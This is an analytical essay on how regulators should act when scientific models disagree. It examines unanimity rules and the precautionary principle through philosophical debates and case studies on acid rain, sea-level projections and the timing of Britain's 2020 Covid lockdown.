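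Adding models makes the problem worse. Ten independent models with the same error rates would all detect a real danger only 11 per cent of the time. If only six of the ten had to agree, they would detect 97 per cent of dangers, with about one or two false alarms in every 10,000 harmless cases.

Correlated errors reduce the differences in cost between thresholds. For the last column of the table, suppose that half the time a shared assumption makes all five models give the same answer, and otherwise they err independently. Requiring three of five is still best, but its cost rises from 66 to 178. The cost of requiring all five falls from 672 to 481, because models that share errors are less likely to disagree. If all five were copies of one model, every threshold would cost 290, the same as using one model. A unanimity rule therefore does less harm when the models are near-copies, but the regulator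 then gains little from having five.

### Why a veto rewards dissent

A unanimity rule makes it easy for a company that profits from the status quo to delay regulation. The company needs only one more model that favours doing nothing and is plausible enough for the regulator to accept. It doesn't have to refute the models that forecast harm or persuade most scientists that they are wrong. In the example, if the regulator had only models B and C, an opponent of regulation would gain a great deal by adding model A. Because intermediate models cannot block action, the rule also gives opponents a reason to promote the most extreme model that the regulator might accept.

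Private industries and think tanks have funded dissenting research to create doubt and stall regulations, according to *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*. The best-known case is the tobacco industry, which questioned whether smoking causes lung cancer, as the philosopher Katherine Furman recalls in a review of *The Fight against Doubt*.

It can be hard to tell such tactics from honest disagreement. Bewley argues that in wage negotiations, when a firm's prospects are hard to assess, workers and owners may honestly disagree about a fair wage even if they have the same information. No outsider can then say who is right, he argues, so both sides can misrepresent their opinions. He suggests that strikes and lockouts help limit this posturing because they make holding out expensive. Under a unanimity rule, however, a company that holds out against regulation may keep earning money from the disputed product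 for as long as the disagreement lasts.

Regulators could try to keep bad-faith models out of the plausible set. But the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann examined several ways of identifying harmful dissent in their 2018 book, which Furman reviews, and found that each would also exclude useful disagreement. Excluding scientists with a financial interest, for example, would rule out Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change who had investments in alternative energy. Tests of good faith or scientific credentials had the same problem.

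The philosopher Boaz Miller disagrees and proposes three conditions that mark dissent as inappropriate: the process that produced it is politically illegitimate, it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and it relies on standards of evidence outside the accepted range. These conditions could help a regulator screen models, and the one about standards of evidence seems the easiest to apply. But under a unanimity rule, screening has to be almost perfect, because a single spurious model can block a decision. If a regulator correctly rejects 95 per cent of spurious models and opponents submit 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent, assuming that the mistakes are independent. Stricter screening would lower this figure but would also reject more honest dissenters, some of whom may be right.

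De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2012) write in *Scientific dissent and public policy* that dissent helps scientists find unjustified assumptions and flawed methods and develop alternative models. In their later book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, they recommend making the scientific community more trustworthy and being more realistic about the limits of science in policymaking. On this view, the fault lies in demanding consensus before acting, because dissent can delay a policy only if somebody has made agreement a condition for it.

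Furman describes a case in which even agreement among scientists did not settle policy, because the dispute was about values rather than safety. The United States Food and Drug Administration found an emergency contraceptive pill safe and effective for females of all ages, but the government continued to restrict non-prescription sales to those aged 17 or over until the courts overturned the decision.

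The reply does not cover every way dissent does harm. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki came to distrust mainstream scientists on HIV and AIDS, partly because he suspected them of racism, so he consulted dissenters instead. Furman reports that this led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. De Melo-Martín and Intemann attribute the disaster to the loss of trust. That seems right, but a government that distrusts most scientists could reach the same result under many decision rules. Dropping the unanimity requirement removes one large incentive to manufacture dissent, but not all of them.

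Other thresholds can be manipulated too. If the regulator acts whenever any one model predicts harm, activists who want a ban need only one such model. If the regulator requires a fixed share of the models, either side can try to change the share by adding models. A threshold of three out of five is harder to exploit than unanimity because an opponent of action would have to remove or replace several models instead of one. The regulator still has to control which models count.

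A demand for consensus can also tempt people who favour action to conceal disagreement. The Conversation's *Forcing consensus is bad for science and society* warns that "faux unanimity" hides dissent that matters for policy. Courts that decide by majority have less reason to hide it. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* endorses the political theorist Pamuk's suggestion that expert bodies publish dissenting opinions, as the United States Supreme Court does. Dissenters could then put their case to the public without stopping the decision.

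### When unanimity is worth having

If a measure passes the unanimity test, the regulator can justify it to everyone whose model is in the set. Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. Unanimous preferences are objectively rational. Someone who trusts only model A and someone who trusts only model C would both accept them, which is valuable when a measure burdens people who distrust the regulator's preferred model. Baldwin notes, in favour of leaving the ranking incomplete, that any method of filling the gaps requires further subjective choices.

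Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as hard evidence is subjective, much like choosing a significance level in statistics. The justification unanimity provides therefore depends on which models the regulator admits. A regulator who admits only two models will find unanimity far more often than one who admits ten, and people whose models the regulator rejected may remain unconvinced.

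Requiring unanimity also protects against acting by mistake when the danger is rare and the remedy is expensive. Suppose that only one hazard in 1,000 is real, instead of one in ten, and that the five models have the same error rates as before. The probability of danger is now about 48 per cent if four models raise an alarm and one does not, and about 97 per cent if all five do. If acting by mistake is as bad as missing a real danger, the regulator should wait for all five. Requiring unanimity may therefore be sensible before an irreversible measure against an unlikely threat, provided that the models are reasonably accurate and their errors are independent.

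Both advantages apply only to measures that the rule approves, not to the status quo that continues when it approves nothing. In the example, a regulator could not justify doing nothing to someone who trusts model B or model C. Doing nothing is the best option under model A, so defaulting to it has the same effect as following the most optimistic of the three models, without anyone having to argue that this model is the best. The default also does not protect against serious errors, since doing nothing under model C leads to a loss of 200, the largest in the table.

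Gilboa and colleagues hold that decisions eventually have to be made, so they do not treat the lack of a unanimous preference as a reason to keep the status quo. The final choice should respect every unanimous preference, and a second rule, in their case a worst-case rule, should settle the remaining comparisons. A regulator following this approach could discard the fourth option in the example because the moderate measure beats it under every model, but would still have to choose between N, M and S on their merits.

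## Whether danger or safety must be agreed

When a rule requires models to agree, the same forecasts can lead to opposite decisions depending on whether the models must agree on danger or on safety. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide. Model A forecasts no serious harm, while models B and C do. If the models must agree that the pesticide is dangerous before the regulator can restrict it, model A's forecast is enough to allow its sale. If they must agree that it is safe before the regulator can permit it, the forecast from either B or C is enough to keep it off the market.

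If the errors of the five models from the previous section are independent, all five agree on danger for about 33 of the same 1,000 cases and on safety for about 531. They split over the remaining 436, of which 67 are dangerous and 369 are harmless. The decision in these split cases depends on whether the models must agree on danger before precautions are taken or on safety before they are skipped.

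A regulator who requires agreement on danger before blocking anything permits all 436, while requiring agreement on safety blocks them all. Requiring agreement on safety is the less serious mistake if missing a danger is more than about 5.5 times as bad as blocking something harmless. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, both requirements do much worse than acting whenever any three models predict danger.

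Adding models makes a rule that requires agreement on danger more permissive and a rule that requires agreement on safety more restrictive. Ten such models rarely all flag a real danger, as the previous section showed, so the first rule restricts very little. At least one of the ten flags a harmless activity 65 per cent of the time, so the second rule blocks most harmless activities.

Policy debates usually treat this choice as a question about the burden of proof. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* lists shifting that burden to an activity's proponents as one of the four central components of the Wingspread statement. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, doubts that the burden should move. He thinks it lies with anyone who makes a claim, and he asks why people who already believe that genetically modified food is safe should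 change their minds without a reason. This is a good objection to a rule about belief, but a regulator can withhold a permit without believing that the food is dangerous.

Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, favour treating a burden of proof as only a means to some further goal, such as giving more weight to avoiding certain outcomes. On that view, the regulator should first compare the two kinds of error and then decide who has to prove what.

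### Sprenger's condition for allowing a hazard

In *Environmental Risk Analysis*, the philosopher Jan Sprenger (2012) requires models to agree that an action is safe before it is permitted. He rejects attempts to turn the precautionary principle into a rule for choosing between options. He also thinks that equating precaution with a careful survey of the options says too little, because such a survey is useful in almost any decision. In his view, precaution has implications for how scientists build, evaluate and use models.

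His main example comes from climate economics. In 1991 the economist William Nordhaus used a model to compare the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions with the damage from warming. In the model, the best policy was to cut emissions very little if the damage was low or medium, and substantially, by about 33 per cent, if it was high. The model included some hazards, such as more hurricanes and floods in the United States, but left out others, such as political tensions over water shortages. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review concluded the opposite, that the benefits of immediate cuts clearly outweigh the costs.

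Sprenger argues that a policy of small cuts would not be precautionary enough even if everyone regarded Nordhaus's model as the best available. Any one model of such a complicated subject gives incomplete knowledge, so a government should compare several. It could defend making no cuts as a precautionary policy only if most of the models predicted that cutting emissions would cost significantly more than adapting to a warmer climate. He puts the burden of proof on the case against cuts because people have some control over the cost of cutting emissions but may have none over the cost of unchecked warming. He thought the emerging consensus among climate economists favoured early cuts.

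Sprenger then argues more generally that an act allowing an environmental hazard has taken due account of precaution if "diverse, structurally different models indicate that these hazards may be negligible". The models might represent different systems, work at different scales, use different physical reasoning or cover different periods. He thinks this reading is easiest to defend when no single model is the best. As he words it, such agreement is sufficient for a permission to count as precautionary. He seems to regard it as necessary too, since he calls robustness "essential" in his subtitle and rejects a permission that lacks such support in his climate argument.

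In the example with three options and three models, doing nothing (N) leaves harm of 0, 60 and 200 under models A, B and C. The hazard appears negligible only under A, so the regulator cannot call doing nothing precautionary. Under the unanimity rule with inertia, N continued by default because no measure beat it under every model, whereas under Sprenger's condition N is the option that needs support.

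The models must differ structurally, because otherwise a company could satisfy the condition with several copies of one reassuring model. Sprenger is less definite about how many models have to agree. He requires "most" of them in his climate argument but gives no proportion in his general statement. If most is enough, a minority of alarming models can't block an activity, and the condition is much milder than requiring unanimous agreement on safety.

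Sprenger considers averaging the models' forecasts less precautionary than comparing them, and he cites the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in support of comparison. In 2007 the panel summarised the conclusions that held across its models, including that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air was very unlikely to cause less than 1.5 degrees of warming. Sprenger says that unanimity raises confidence in this conclusion because the biases of individual models can cancel out. Biases that the models share do not cancel out, which is another reason to require models that differ in structure.

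Sprenger answers two objections. The first is that people want robust conclusions in any field, so robustness can't be what distinguishes precaution. He replies that knowledge about the environment can change quickly and international agreements are hard to reverse, so it is especially risky to base them on assumptions that hold in only one scenario. This explains why robustness matters so much for climate treaties, but it would apply equally to any other decision that is slow to make and hard to undo. The second objection is that he gives scientists too large a part in a principle meant for policymakers. He replies that a strict division between assessing risks and making policy is unrealistic. He also extends robustness to cases with a single model, such as one about saving the Sumatran rhinoceros, by asking how wrong the model's estimates can be before a different option looks better.

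### When the restriction is hazardous too

Sprenger's climate argument compares a hazard with the cost of preventing it, which he regards as partly controllable. Many restrictions, however, create hazards as serious as the ones they remove. Sunstein (2002) bases his objection to the strong precautionary principle on such cases in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He accepts that the principle requires regulation only when a risk is scientifically plausible, but he sets this threshold very low.

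Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have helped them. A ban on nuclear power is likely to increase the use of coal and other fossil fuels. Expensive regulations can reduce incomes, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. In each case, the precautionary principle counts against the restriction as well as the activity it restricts.

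Sunstein's figures for arsenic in American drinking water show how far forecasts about a remedy can diverge. In the worst case, a limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering the limit to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, so the expense alone might cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. If the lower limit prevented 100 deaths, it could save as many as 96 lives on balance, but if it prevented only six, it could lead to a net loss of as many as 23. Sunstein does not endorse any of the estimates linking spending to deaths, and he notes that researchers dispute the link. The estimates only have to be plausible for his argument to hold, because the strong principle requires only plausibility.

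Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They mind a new loss more than a benefit they never receive, and many assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human intervention. The same habits can influence which option the models must agree is safe. An official who asks whether the models agree that nuclear power is safe will probably get a different answer from one who asks whether they agree that banning it is safe.

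Sprenger's condition is open to this objection if it applies to restrictions too. A ban on nuclear power also allows an environmental hazard, the extra pollution from coal. If diverse models must indicate that this hazard may be negligible, both the ban and the power stations could fail the condition.

The three-option example can produce the same deadlock. Suppose the costs of the measures are harms to health, and only harm below 15 is negligible. Doing nothing fails because models B and C forecast harm of 60 and 200. The moderate measure fails because it leaves harm of 80 under model C. The strict measure leaves harm of at most 10 but causes 50 itself, so it fails too. It passes if the regulator considers only the original hazard, but this ignores the harm of 50 that the measure causes.

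Requiring unanimity in favour of an option has a similar result. Elkin suggests one possible rule for choosing when experts disagree, which permits an act only if it has the highest expected value under every expert's probabilities. Each of the three options is best under only one model, so this rule would permit none of them. The regulator would face the kind of paralysis Sunstein describes, caused here by disagreement between models.

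Sprenger's remark about control suggests placing the burden on the option whose harm would be harder to limit once it had begun. This favours cutting emissions, since a government can repeal an expensive climate law much faster than it can cool the planet. The approach helps less when both options could cause lasting harm. Koplin and colleagues discuss editing the genes of human embryos, which might introduce harmful mutations that later generations would inherit, but could also remove disease-causing genes that they would otherwise inherit.

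### Steel's reply

Steel describes the criticism of the precautionary principle as a dilemma. Critics say that weak versions are trivial, because nobody demands complete certainty before acting, and that strong versions are incoherent, because precautions can themselves do harm. Koplin and colleagues dispute that weak versions are trivial, pointing out that uncertainty delayed effective regulation of lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke.

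Steel thinks most answers to the charge of incoherence fail. Some authors would apply the principle only once the evidence of harm passes a fixed threshold, but evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may pass it too. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests considering only the danger that is salient in the context. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, even if widespread use breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving resistance out of the decision. Other authors argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But a government that regulates is acting, so any harm from its regulation would fall under the weightier duty.

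Steel's answer combines his Meta-Precautionary Principle, which rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction against a serious threat, with a requirement that precautions be proportionate. A proportionate precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it. It should also be efficient, meaning that the regulator prefers the less costly of the consistent precautions.

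Requiring consistency addresses Sunstein's examples. If a version of the precautionary principle bans nuclear power because of a plausible catastrophe but would also ban the coal plants that replace it, that version cannot justify the switch to coal. The regulator must find a version that distinguishes the two or consider another precaution, such as a replacement with smaller risks. Steel accepts that sometimes no version will work. If none can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle cannot justify one.

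It is less clear how well this works when models disagree about the remedy as well as the threat. The following table gives invented forecasts of harm for two cases in which a regulator can allow or ban an activity.

| Harm forecast | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: from the activity | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Case 1: from the ban | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: from the activity | 0 | 0 | 200 |
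| Case 2: from the ban | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Suppose each version of the principle requires a given number of models to forecast a given amount of harm. Counting models is a crude measure of evidence that Steel does not propose, but it makes his conditions easy to test.

In case 1, a version that needs only one forecast of at least 60 rules out both the activity and the ban, so it cannot justify either. A version that needs two such forecasts rules out only the activity, so it can justify the ban. No version of this kind rules out the ban alone. Steel's consistency condition therefore clearly favors the ban, even though model A forecasts more harm from the ban than from the activity.

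In case 2, a version of the precautionary principle triggered by one forecast of at least 100 rules out only the activity, while a version triggered by two forecasts of at least 60 rules out only the ban. Both versions are consistent, but they require opposite decisions. Efficiency is no basis for choosing between them here, because the models also disagree about which course is less costly. Nor is the Meta-Precautionary Principle, because both versions lead to a definite decision.

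Steel therefore avoids the objection that precaution must contradict itself. His conditions are most useful when the threat is more serious and better supported by evidence than the side effects of the remedy. When one severe forecast conflicts with two moderate ones, the regulator still needs a way to decide which matters more. Someone who already wants a particular outcome can also choose the version of the precautionary principle that produces it.

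### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a different charge, that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He proves two theorems, and his 2007 article states the conflict in terms of four conditions:

- **Precaution:** if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad.
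- **Archimedes:** if a good outcome becomes less likely and a worse but non-fatal one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance:** prefer an act that does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world and better in one.
- **Total order:** preferences rank every pair of acts and are transitive, so that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

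A "fatal" outcome is any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. Peterson's weakest version of the precaution condition applies only if both fatal outcomes have a non-negligible probability and one is sufficiently more likely than the other.

The main conflict is between precaution and the Archimedean condition. Suppose option X has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 49 per cent chance of a good result worth 0 and a 50 per cent chance of an excellent result worth 10. Option Y has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, an 8 per cent chance of the good result and a 90 per cent chance of the excellent one. If the catastrophe is worth −400, both options have an expected value of 1, so Y's better prospects exactly offset its extra risk and the decision-maker should be indifferent between them. But if doubling the chance of catastrophe counts as a sufficient increase, precaution rules out this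 indifference by requiring a strict preference for X.

Peterson rejects the precaution condition because he regards the other three as fundamental. He adds that a principle of avoiding danger whenever we lack knowledge would prohibit most clinical trials, although trials are the only way to find out whether a new drug is safe.

Thomas Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* raises three objections. One is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas some authors think precaution matters most when nobody can draw up a complete list, as when chlorofluorocarbons unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. Another is that the Archimedean condition begs the question. Supporters of precaution think some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to make up for them, and the condition assumes the opposite.

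His third objection is that Peterson's weakest precaution condition considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that one method kills the crew in a single situation with probability 0.2, and the other kills them in any of five situations, each with probability 0.08. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 0.08 is less than 0.2, although that method's total probability of killing the crew is 0.4. If the regulator describes the five situations as one, the condition favours the first method instead.

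Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintained that he could meet every objection. He said his theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that outcomes can in principle be ranked by likelihood and desirability. He also preferred the description that combines the five situations. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepted the reply about likelihoods but doubted that every pair of outcomes is comparable in value, and said Peterson had not explained why that description was better. On his reading, the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and a supporter of precaution who rejects the Archimedean condition is "just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to".

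Boyer-Kassem seems right that this does not prove incoherence, but the theorem does show what a supporter of the precaution condition has to accept. In the example, they must choose X even if the excellent result is a cure for a painful disease that affects millions of people.

### Stewart's extension

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to outcomes of incommensurable value, where neither outcome is better than the other and they are not equally good. Stewart (2024) extends it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* by dropping the assumption that people can rank all their options. He assumes only that a person finds at least one option acceptable in any set. He also allows for deep uncertainty by not requiring every pair of events to be ranked by likelihood. Under his unanimity rule, one event counts as at least as likely as another if every probability distribution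 in a set makes it so.

Stewart's first theorem concerns a version that rules out whichever option is more likely to be catastrophic and permits both if the likelihoods are equal. Suppose two designs for a dam each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. The first has a 9 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000, and the second reverses these chances. This version permits both designs, although it is clearly better for the smaller disaster to be the more likely one. Stewart proves that the version is inconsistent with that idea. He acknowledges that a supporter of precaution might drop the part about equal likelihoods, which causes the problem here.

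Stewart's second theorem uses a weaker precaution condition, which applies only to options with one catastrophic outcome each. The condition fails if there is even one pair of options in which the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable, so anyone who would accept option Y in the example has already rejected the condition. The theorem does not require a benefit that exactly offsets the extra risk, so it avoids Steel's complaint that there is no non-arbitrary way to say how large that benefit would be. It also avoids the problem of the nuclear leak, because Stewart combines all the situations that lead to the same outcome.

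The result is hard to avoid, but it is close to a restatement of the disagreement. The precaution condition rules out a certain trade-off in every case, while the other condition allows it in at least one. The theorem is a problem for people who want a rule without exceptions and also want to make exceptions. Someone who rejects every such trade-off can accept the rule without contradiction.

### Which versions these results reach

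Sunstein's objection applies to precautionary principles that require action against any plausible harm, including harm from regulation. It does not apply to weak versions such as the Rio wording, which Sunstein calls "unobjectionable". A rule that requires agreement on safety is open to the same objection if it covers every option, including restricting the activity. If the rule covers only the activity, it allows a decision but may ignore serious harm from the restriction.

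The theorems of Peterson and Stewart apply to rules that always reject the option more likely to cause a catastrophe. Several versions of the precautionary principle do not imply such a rule, although Peterson thinks every plausible version does. The Rio wording does not rank options, and Sprenger's condition depends on whether a hazard is negligible according to the models, without comparing the chances of catastrophe. The worst-case rule, which compares options by their worst forecast across the models, can allow an option with a higher chance of catastrophe if its benefits under each model are large enough.

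The theorems apply to even fewer cases when models disagree. On Stewart's account of likelihood, his precaution conditions rule out an option as riskier only if every distribution makes it more likely to be catastrophic. If one model assigns a higher probability of catastrophe to the activity and another assigns a higher probability to the ban, the conditions rule out neither. They therefore give a supporter of precaution no guidance in many of the cases where models disagree most.

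Peterson accepts precaution as a rule about evidence. In March 2006 six volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them a new drug, TGN1412, at almost the same time. Peterson thinks that if the researchers had presumed the drug dangerous until they had evidence that it was safe, they would have spaced out the doses. But his rule for divided experts, as Elkin reports it, permits people to believe whatever at least some of the experts believe. When experts split over a hazard, officials may believe either side, so the rule does not establish whether experts must agree that something is dangerous or that it is safe.

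Stewart suggests that people can keep both trade-offs and precaution by applying them in order. They first keep only the options that are best under at least one plausible probability distribution, and then choose the one with the best worst-case expected value. If the plausible distributions are those of models A, B and C, all three options in the example pass the first step. Their largest losses are 200, 100 and 60, so the regulator takes the strict measure. The philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. If only a loss above 150 is catastrophic, their first step rules out doing nothing, and the regulator then needs probabilities for the three models to choose between the moderate and the strict measure.

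## What happened when governments waited for agreement, and when they did not

Governments rarely say they follow a unanimity rule. Ministers say that the science is unsettled, or that they are taking expert advice, and historians have to work out whether disagreement between forecasts caused a delay or excused one that ministers wanted anyway. Disagreement was mostly an excuse in American acid-rain policy, and it played little part in the British delay over Covid-19. Two drastic measures that later looked doubtful, a cull of farm animals and a mass vaccination, followed advice from experts who broadly agreed.

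### Acid rain and ten years of research

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which turn into acids in the air and reach the ground in rain, snow or fog. Around 1980, Canada and the north-eastern American states wanted these emissions cut, but states that mined or burned a lot of coal opposed the cuts. Congress authorised a ten-year research programme, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, to coordinate the work of six federal agencies.

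Scientists largely agreed that the emissions made rain more acidic, but they disagreed about how much damage the acid did and whether halving emissions would roughly halve the acid falling on distant lakes. In 1983, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, addressed the second question. It found no evidence that the relationship departed strongly from proportionality across eastern North America as a whole, though nobody could yet say which power stations were harming which lakes. The same year, a panel appointed by the White House recommended starting to cut emissions without waiting for complete knowledge. In January 1984, President Reagan instead proposed doubling research funding.

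The demand for more certainty therefore came from the administration, not from its scientific advisers. The delay also ended for political reasons. In 1989 George H. W. Bush, who had promised action on acid rain, succeeded Reagan, and a senator from Maine replaced one from coal-mining West Virginia as Senate majority leader. In 1990, before the research programme had published its final assessment, Congress required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 million tons below their 1980 level.

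Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, use the programme's own 1996 assessment to reject the claim, still made by some critics of regulation, that acid rain was a false alarm. Most forests showed no known damage by then, but acid had harmed some highly sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, and the damage could have spread if emissions had stayed high. The harm to forests was narrower than the most alarming forecasts, which partly supports the people who wanted to wait, but it does not show that the models were their reason for waiting.

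### The missing ice in the sea-level projections

Disagreement had a larger role in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors must agree on a text that governments then approve line by line. The report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the 21st century, depending on emissions. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this, and the published estimates provided no agreed basis for a number.

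The report explained that faster ice flow, which its range left out, might add 10 to 20 centimetres if it grew in step with temperature, that larger values were possible, and that it could not give an upper bound. But the range was easier to quote than this caveat, and a coastal planner who compared it with the 9 to 88 centimetres in the previous report, from 2001, would have seen the worst case shrink by almost a third. Part of the difference came from changes in dates and method, and none of it came from a discovery that the ice was more stable than people had thought.

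*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews with the reports' authors to explain why the panel gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. New observations had undermined the old models, but the way the panel chose its authors and divided them into writing groups also mattered. Requiring agreement seems to have had a real effect here, though an unusual one, since nobody vetoed a policy. The authors could not agree on a number for the worst hazard, so they left it out of the main range, which had the same effect on the total as entering zero.

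The 2021 report dealt with the problem differently. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, and stated separately that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. The models still disagreed, but the separate statement allowed the report to include a low-confidence possibility without endorsing it.

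The effects of the earlier omission are hard to judge. Governments did not have to rely on the panel's range. In 2008, a Dutch committee on flood protection commissioned its own high scenario and recommended preparing for a rise of 65 to 130 centimetres by 2100, a range that includes the sinking of the land. Other planners may have built lower defences than they would have with the fuller account, but most of those defences have not yet been tested.

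### Britain in early 2020

The British government announced voluntary measures against Covid-19, including self-isolation and social distancing, on 16 March 2020, and a mandatory lockdown a week later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined these decisions. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) summarises her verdict on all four UK governments as "too little, too late".

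In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett describes ministers who hesitated despite knowing the danger, not because their modellers disagreed. All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus, with very many deaths. They also knew that it had spread beyond China and that the Chinese authorities were reporting too few serious cases. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" and says the governments relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

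The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports Hallett's finding that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and initially advised ministers to hold back restrictions until nearer the peak, partly so that immunity would build up. Dominic Cummings, then the Prime Minister's chief adviser, has accused the Inquiry of rewriting history, but he also says the experts advised against any serious restrictions. By the middle of March the advice had changed, and Hallett describes the new advice as clear and compelling.

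The early delay therefore owed more to a mistaken consensus than to a lack of consensus. The main advisory body, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), gave its advice by consensus. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends this practice on the grounds that consensus advice summarises current knowledge, including its uncertainties, and does not require anyone to suppress dissent. Even so, a minister who reads one agreed text may not learn how worried some of its contributors were. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reports that in June 2020 Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, asked in a private message why scientists who now favoured an earlier lockdown had not made their anxieties public at the time. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two academics who are among the Inquiry's sharpest critics, object in *Covid Inquiry Module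 2 report published* (2025) that Hallett did not explore why advisers left some faulty assumptions unchallenged.

In his statement to Parliament on the report, in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025), Keir Starmer, by then Prime Minister, acknowledged the finding that the advice had lacked proper economic and social modelling. Ministers had several models estimating deaths without restrictions, but nothing of similar quality on the effects of closing schools and businesses.

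The autumn of 2020 is a clearer case of delay that scientific disagreement did not cause. Scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic, and testing and data had improved greatly. England's second lockdown began on 5 November. Hallett calls the repetition of the same failures "inexcusable" and thinks a short lockdown in September might have made the November one shorter and milder, or conceivably unnecessary.

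### How many lives the week cost

Hallett concluded that the first lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modelled infections, hospital admissions and deaths by age, with care homes represented separately, and fitted the model to English records of deaths, tests, hospital admissions and antibodies. They then reran it with the dates of the restrictions changed.

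| Start of the first lockdown | Estimated deaths in the first wave | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The estimates are lopsided because an epidemic grows exponentially. In the model, acting a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths, and acting a week later would have added 84,200. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented only about 8,300 deaths before December. If the model is even roughly right, a government that spends a week seeking agreement while infections are growing cannot make up for the delay by being stricter afterwards.

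Subtracting the ends of the interval from 48,600 gives a saving of between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a second model and gives a higher figure. It estimates that there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases, if the measures had come a week earlier.

Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from different growth rates for infections. In the simplest epidemic model, infections multiply by some factor g each week until restrictions begin, so starting a week earlier divides the whole wave by g and prevents a share 1 − 1/g of it. The 48 per cent reduction in deaths that the Inquiry quoted corresponds to a g of about 1.9, with infections doubling roughly every seven and a half days. A 74 per cent reduction corresponds to a g of about 3.8, with infections doubling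 in less than four days. Both real models are more complicated, but they share the assumption, which neither can test, that people would have responded to restrictions a week earlier, when far fewer were dying, much as they did in late March.

In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for claiming that modelling had "established" the reduction. He also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the lives saved by introducing voluntary measures from about 9 March and then a lockdown on 16 March. A lockdown on 16 March without the earlier voluntary measures would presumably have saved fewer people. Humpherson did not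 question the Inquiry's conclusion about timing.

Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, and noted that the body of the report had used more cautious wording. But he maintained that the finding rested on all the evidence Hallett had heard, not on one model.

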